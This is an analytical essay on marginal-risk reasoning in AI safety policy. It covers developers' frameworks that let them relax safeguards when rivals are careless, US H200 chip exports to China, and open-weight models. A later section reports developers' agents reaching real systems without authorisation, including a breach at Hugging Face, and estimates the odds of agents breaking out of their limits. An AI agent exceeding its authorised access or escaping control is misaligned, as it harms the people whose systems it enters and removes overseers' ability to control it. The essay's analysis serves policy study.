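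Assuming that a better model must be much more dangerous would be just as risky. Models already did very well on written biology tests in 2025, but only about 5 per cent of the AI group completed the trial's core tasks. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 per cent. Only another trial could show how far newer models have closed the gap between written tests and laboratory work.

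### When a rival's model is the baseline

The participants could switch freely between three companies' models, so the trial could measure only their combined effect. If Google had withdrawn its models, the participants would probably have used the other two companies'. Each company could therefore have said truthfully that its own models made almost no difference, even if the three together had doubled the success rate.

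Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have died anyway, but some courts would still hold all five operators liable.

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published rules for managing severe AI risks, and at least six of them referred to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of competitors' models. Meta's rules were among the most sweeping, classing a model as "critical" only if a given catastrophe would not happen "without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies offer equally dangerous models, neither is critical.

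OpenAI's clause is more cautious. The marginal risk section of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, covers the case where a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and if lowering them "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the idea of adjusting safeguards in response to a rival's still drew criticism.

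OpenAI may change or drop the clause. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The safety posts OpenAI published between 7 October and 9 November 2026 do not include a new version.

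Anthropic has gone further in making its obligations depend on its rivals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if those safeguards were not ready. But an exception in Version 2.2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a careless rival reached the same level of capability.

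Since version 3 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of its industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares OpenAI's clause with the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026.

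| | OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a careless rival | OpenAI may lower safeguards that it would otherwise require | Anthropic may go ahead without meeting its industry-wide standard |
| Minimum safeguards | Stronger than the rival's | Those in Anthropic's own plans |
| Approval | The clause names nobody | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, plus the board and an independent trust if marginal risk plays a major part |
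| What the company must publish | The change, and information showing that it meets the conditions | What it knows about rivals, how this affected the decision, the expected benefits and its efforts to get governments to act |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving models that could automate AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained or no longer thinks its lead is significant. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The promises do not cover a close race with at least one careless competitor, when the temptation to neglect safety would be greatest. In a note on version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

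### The case for looking at rivals

Developers defend these clauses by arguing that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack, and a rival's model without safeguards would help all of them. If they would all switch to the rival, a careful company's safeguards prevent no attacks but still cost money and inconvenience honest users.

Anthropic argues that restraint could do harm. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

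Safeguards do have drawbacks for developers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing cost of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that its pause in September had hurt its competitive position.

The argument works best for a company that is more careful than its rivals, but most companies probably believe they are. If five developers each continue because the other four would, all five continue, even if all of them would have preferred a general pause. Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem and says the best solution would be for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all leading developers. Until that happens, its policy governs its own conduct in the race but gives it little power to slow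 the race.

### What a company would have to know

To lower its safeguards without adding to the total risk, a company would have to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would make no real difference. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably establish any of this.

Companies have trouble assessing even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them. Judging a rival's safeguards is harder because companies keep some of them secret and outsiders cannot always infer them from how a model behaves. OpenAI acknowledged in its November statement that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals' standards are comparable, which is hard to reconcile with a clause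 that requires it to confirm those standards rigorously.

Even correct information about the rival may not be enough to measure the risk a model adds. In the cyberattack example, suppose that 20 of the 100 people have never heard of the rival's model or find it too difficult to run. They won't switch to it, so the careful company's safeguards still stop 20 attacks. Some attackers may also get further with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. The developers' argument therefore depends on how easily attackers can replace one model with another, and the companies' published rules do not explain how they would measure this.

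The argument fails more clearly for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of users. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000 would harm 100 people if it had ten million users. If a competitor with 200 million users lowered its safeguards to the same level, it would harm another 2,000 people, no fewer than if the first company had been careful.

The same is true if a model might escape its developer's control. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model has a 1 per cent chance of causing such an event, two could double that chance. For ten independent models, the chance would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent. Assuming independence is a simplification, because models with the same flaw might all fail together, and escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

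A rule tied to rivals can also let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 30 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 31 per cent and still keep its promise to remain more protective than the rival. Almost all the protection would then have to come from its other promise, not to meaningfully increase the overall risk, which depends on what counts as a meaningful increase.

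### Ten negligible increases

A company might reasonably call a 3 per cent increase in risk negligible. But suppose that ten releases, from one company or several, each add 3 per cent to the risk left by the one before. The total becomes

1.03^10 = 1.344

times the original risk, an increase of about 34 per cent. After 24 releases, the risk has doubled. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and Kennedy's advisers had a similar worry about the missiles that might follow the first 16 in Cuba.

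A fixed baseline would show the increase. If the limit is a 5 per cent increase and each developer compares its model with the latest one on the market, all ten releases pass. If they compare every model with the situation before the first release, the second already exceeds the limit, at 6.1 per cent. Anthropic's 2023 baseline for new weapons has this advantage because later releases cannot change it. A baseline that follows the market rises with each release, especially if some releases are open-weight models that nobody can withdraw.

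How much the 34 per cent increase matters depends on the starting point. A one-in-a-million annual risk of catastrophe would still be tiny, but a 5 per cent risk would rise to 6.7 per cent, and the ten negligible steps would together have added more danger than most governments would knowingly accept. Developers can't distinguish these cases from estimates of marginal risk alone. Anthropic's policy partly deals with this by requiring the company to publish a report every three to six months on the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledge when that risk is significant even if its own contribution is small. However, no level of risk obliges the company to stop outside the two situations in which it has promised to delay.

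A trial like Hong's also could not check whether each step was as small as 3 per cent. An increase of that size would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6 to 6.8 per cent. Researchers would need about 250,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. Detecting the combined effect of all ten releases, a rise from 6.6 to 8.9 per cent, would take about 2,200 people in each group. That would still be a very large laboratory study, but it would need less than a hundredth as many people as a test of any single release.

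## AI chips, open models and agents outside their maker's control

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards or switch the model off, but it gives up that control if it publishes the model's weights. A chip maker loses control of the processors it sells, and a developer can lose control of an agent even when the agent runs on the developer's own servers. The American government has had to judge chip sales in more detail than open models or agents, because it requires a licence to export advanced chips to China.

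### The H200 decision

In December 2025, President Donald Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 processor, which developers use to train and run AI models, to approved Chinese companies. Nvidia's better Blackwell chips remained off limits. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites one unnamed person familiar with the discussions, who said Trump allowed the sale after concluding that it carried a lower security risk because Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, already offered AI systems with comparable performance.

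The baseline was therefore what Chinese buyers could get at home. Officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips. John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, disputed the comparison in a letter to the commerce secretary that week. He accepted that Huawei's system was faster, but it needed 384 chips to Nvidia's 72. He argued that a country's total computing power decides its progress in AI, and that about 75 per cent of the world's computing power was in the United States.

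Both claims can be true, because one good Huawei system shows that a Chinese buyer can match an American one, but not how many buyers can do so. Estimates of Huawei's output varied widely. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei was expected to make 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, while American officials thought it could make "a few million". Moolenaar doubted that China could make the chip in quantity, because investigators had found that the important parts of existing ones came from Taiwan and South Korea.

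The table shows how much this matters, assuming "a few million" means three million. The 879,000 figure counts chips, some made by AMD, that the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese companies by May 2026. The 600,000 are H200s that were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong that November.

| Huawei's output in 2026 | Added by 879,000 approved chips | Added by 600,000 chips in Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
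| 600,000 | 147% | 100% |
| 3 million | 29% | 20% |

These percentages understate the importance of the imports because they count every chip equally, and Chinese chips don't yet match the H200. They also leave out the chips China already had. Even so, the officials' high estimate of Huawei's output made the sale look about five times less important than the low estimate would have. Similarly, American intelligence overestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs, which made the missiles in Cuba look like a smaller addition to the Soviet arsenal.

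### What the chips are for

The Chinese armed forces do not need hundreds of thousands of chips for most purposes. A laboratory that wants a few thousand to analyse satellite images could probably get them from Huawei or smugglers even if Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H200. Buying H200s legally would be more convenient and might give it better software. This is the strongest argument that the sale adds little to China's military power.

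It works less well if the outcome is the quality of China's most advanced models, which the armed forces could also use. Training those models takes a great deal of computing power, and China appears to be short of it. Moolenaar cited reports that Beijing was rationing the capacity of its main chip factory and that the AI company DeepSeek was relying on smuggled Nvidia chips. Later, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year, to about $900,000. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if Huawei's products were an adequate substitute.

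Critics of selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China mostly talked about military use in general terms. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House committee that the sale would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). He may be right, but nobody has published an estimate of what new capabilities a given number of H200s would give Chinese forces.

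The White House had a further argument, that selling chips would hold back Huawei. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the idea was to sell "not the best but lagging chips" and take market share from the Chinese company, as quoted in Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. Whether this could work depends on how far imports replace Chinese chips:

added computing power = imported chips × (1 − share that replaces Chinese chips)

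If Chinese companies buy 100,000 H200s and therefore buy 80,000 fewer Huawei chips, China gains the equivalent of only 20,000 chips this year, and Huawei has less money for its next design. But if Huawei can still sell everything it makes, the H200s don't replace any of its sales, and China gains all 100,000. The evidence of a shortage suggests the second case was closer to the truth.

Officials also told Semafor that the number of H200s would be too low to help Chinese cloud companies compete abroad. That is hard to reconcile with the hope of slowing Huawei, Nvidia's competitor, because sales that small would do little to hurt it. Some number of chips may be enough to slow Huawei without helping the cloud companies compete abroad, but the administration had not announced a limit when it made the argument.

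### Conditions on the sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security carried out the decision through a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Under the rule, the government reviews each licence application individually instead of presuming it will refuse. The rule covers chips up to fixed limits on processing performance and memory speed. These include the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Blackwell.

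An exporter must certify that American customers will not face delays, and that the buyer is not a military user and will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Before export, an independent American laboratory must test a sample to check the chips' speed. This is the easy part of the judgement, because there is no serious dispute about how fast an H200 is.

The total quantity of a chip product sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of what its manufacturer has shipped to American customers. This protects the American lead in that product, but China can buy more as American sales rise, and each product has its own limit. A cap based on a military outcome would not be tied to American sales, because the number of chips needed to train a particular military system does not depend on them.

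The bureau said the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's, but its explanation gave no estimate of what the chips would add to Chinese forces. Moolenaar had asked for the evidence behind the decision by 15 January, the day the rule appeared, and *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, 2025) announced a similar demand from two senior Democrats. There may be a classified assessment, but three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

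### How many chips arrived

For months, Nvidia exported almost no H200s to China. In late February 2026, a Commerce Department official said that the company had not yet sold any there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). On 14 July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. He also called the quantity "trivial", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

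Sales then rose for a while. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's chip family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but did not say why.

Server prices give a rough estimate of the number of chips. Before the unofficial price tripled, a server with eight chips sold for about $300,000, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips. The true number could be higher, because the server price includes other parts and the smugglers' markup. Even so, it is far below the 600,000 chips that two people told Reuters were in storage in Hong Kong. Presumably, either most of those chips had not yet been counted as sales or the report overstated their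 number.

Beijing was holding up the chips. It had allowed several large internet companies about 10,000 each but did not want the country to depend on American technology. Sacks had complained that the Chinese government had figured out the plan to weaken Huawei. Kessler's "minimal" was accurate when he said it, but only because China had chosen to accept so few. If Beijing changed its mind, the chips could cross the border within days.

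Two days after Kress spoke, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the approvals. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that companies asked to export 3.4 million chips and the government approved about a quarter. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD accounted for 272,000, or 31 per cent, of the approved chips. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether anyone had seriously reviewed the security risk, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. A company's presence on the list makes a promise of civilian use harder to rely on, though it does not show that the company would give its chips to the armed forces.

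A ban on particular chips still allows large purchases of weaker ones. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million Nvidia graphics cards that comply with the export rules, for over $35 billion. Each card is much less useful than an H200 for training a large model, but together they could take over routine work from better chips.

A Chinese company can also rent chips in a data centre outside China, for example in Malaysia, and these could include types that Nvidia may not sell it. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting large rentals of this kind. As Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence if a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to a company based in China or another restricted country.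 That limit equals about 570 chips of 21,000 units each, the fastest that the January rule allows. It applies across linked sites, so a company cannot avoid it by splitting its order among them.

### Models anyone can download

The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If so, some of the computing power that export controls were meant to deny China has already gone into models that anyone, including Americans, can download.

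In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency examined the risk that open weights added beyond closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. The models it assessed are now long out of date, so its conclusion is of little use for judging current ones.

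Its question is still the right one, and the answer depends heavily on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed by about three months on average across a wide range of tests. The lag in one dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software, could be longer or shorter.

With a lag of months, an open release mainly brings forward something that would have happened anyway. Its added harm is roughly

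added harm = extra harm per month × months until someone else releases an equally capable open model

The harm added by releasing an open model depends partly on how soon someone else would publish an equally capable one. If a model would enable four extra cyberattacks a month, releasing it three months before a competitor's equivalent adds 12 attacks, while releasing it a year and a half before adds 72. Similarly, the Cuban missiles gave Moscow a capability about a year before its own ICBM programme would have. But developers who publish their models can too easily claim that a release adds little harm, because each can treat the others' next releases as inevitable.

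The lag also gives defenders time, because a software company can use the best closed model to find and repair flaws before an open model lets everyone look for them. If the open model arrives after three months and repairs take six, attackers have three months to exploit whatever is left. Finishing repairs before the open model arrives removes that window, at least for flaws the closed model can find. A three-month lag may therefore be ample for a web browser, which updates itself, but nearly useless for a power station's control system if engineers can update it only during a yearly shutdown.

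If someone discovers a dangerous use of a closed model after release, its developer can block certain requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version and ask people to switch, but those who want the dangerous one will keep their copies. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model further. Before publishing the weights, the developer therefore has to consider everything people might later learn to do with the model, based only on its own tests. A developer that waits a few months loses some influence and some users, but it can still publish afterwards.

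### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can cause trouble without leaving its developer's computers. In several cases in 2026, developers' agents reached real systems without authorisation. The best known was a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models. Afterwards, OpenAI added monitoring, paused some of its work and began rewriting its safety rules.

The developers had not deployed these agents against anyone, so there was no military gain to weigh against the risk. The cases are closer to that of the Soviet officers who shot down a U-2 over Cuba against clear orders, even though Moscow had custody of the missile. Unlike Moscow, a developer can stop its agents by shutting down the servers they run on, but it first has to notice what they are doing, and an agent can do a great deal before then.

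The number of runs makes rare failures matter. If an agent breaks out of its limits once in 100,000 runs, the chance of at least one breakout in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking out on each run. The chance of at least one breakout is about 1 per cent over 1,000 runs and 63 per cent over 100,000, and a breakout is almost certain over a million. These figures assume that runs are independent, which runs of the same model are not really. A developer that tests an agent 1,000 times and sees no breakout has learned very little about what will happen when customers run it a million times.

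AI agents outside their maker's control would affect relations between rival states mainly through misunderstanding, if at all. A government that finds a foreign company's agent in its network cannot easily tell whether it is a failed experiment or an attack. Schelling argued that governments can win concessions by deliberately raising the risk of disaster, but such an agent raises that risk without any government having decided to, so no one gains a concession.

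### How far the comparison with missiles goes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed sabotage as a form of deterrence, compare AI chips to the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons and want governments to track them in a similar way. In January 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would let Congress oversee chip exports as it does arms sales, according to Bloomberg's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

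Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, oppose limiting who has capable AI models, which is the policy the comparison suggests. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that such limits would take unprecedented international cooperation, because knowledge of how to build these models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They would rather make society better able to withstand misuse. Their objection is stronger for models than for chips, which come from very few factories.

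| | Missile on an ally's soil | Exported chip | Open-weight model | Developer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does its location matter? | Yes, for range and warning | Partly, since users can rent it remotely | No | No, if it has a network connection |
| Who has custody? | The owner, the host or both | The buyer | Everyone with a copy | The developer |
| Can the maker withdraw it? | Yes, if the host cooperates | Rarely | No | Yes, once it notices |
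| Cost of one more | Millions of dollars | Tens of thousands of dollars | Almost nothing | The computing time |

Of the three, chips are the most like missiles. Officials can stop them at a border, as the stockpile in Hong Kong shows, and somebody has to hold them. They also accumulate, so an official who approves 10,000 chips at a time can call each licence negligible, as Kennedy's advisers could have said of each new launcher, and still end up approving 879,000.

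A missile threatens only targets within its range, and each additional missile costs its owner money. Counting launchers was therefore a sensible way to measure the Cuban deployment in 1962, even when analysts got the number wrong. Counting copies of a published AI model is of very little use, because every copy is identical and computing power and skill limit what people can do with it. The important decision is whether to publish the model at all, whereas in Cuba stopping the ships still had some value after the first missiles had arrived.

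The capabilities of chips and AI models are also harder to judge than those of missiles. Soviet and American experts disagreed about the Pershing II's range by 700 kilometres, but they agreed on what a missile does. A chip can help design a drug or a warhead, and users may find new abilities in a model long after its release. Tests before export or publication can therefore miss most of the uses and abilities that will eventually matter.

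The largest difference from nuclear weapons is that AI has no agreed equivalent of assured retaliation. People disputed McNamara's figure of 400 megatons, but they understood that it was meant to show how much was enough to retaliate. Nobody has proposed an amount of computing power at which a state could safely ignore its rival's next data centre.

Officials can still use the nuclear standard for some purposes. Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear retaliation would still prevent domination. An official who accepts this could ask how much closer a shipment of chips would bring China to finding American submarines at sea, and would probably conclude that it makes almost no difference. The same official would need another standard for cyberattacks, conventional war and economic power, where no secure force limits the value of an additional advantage.
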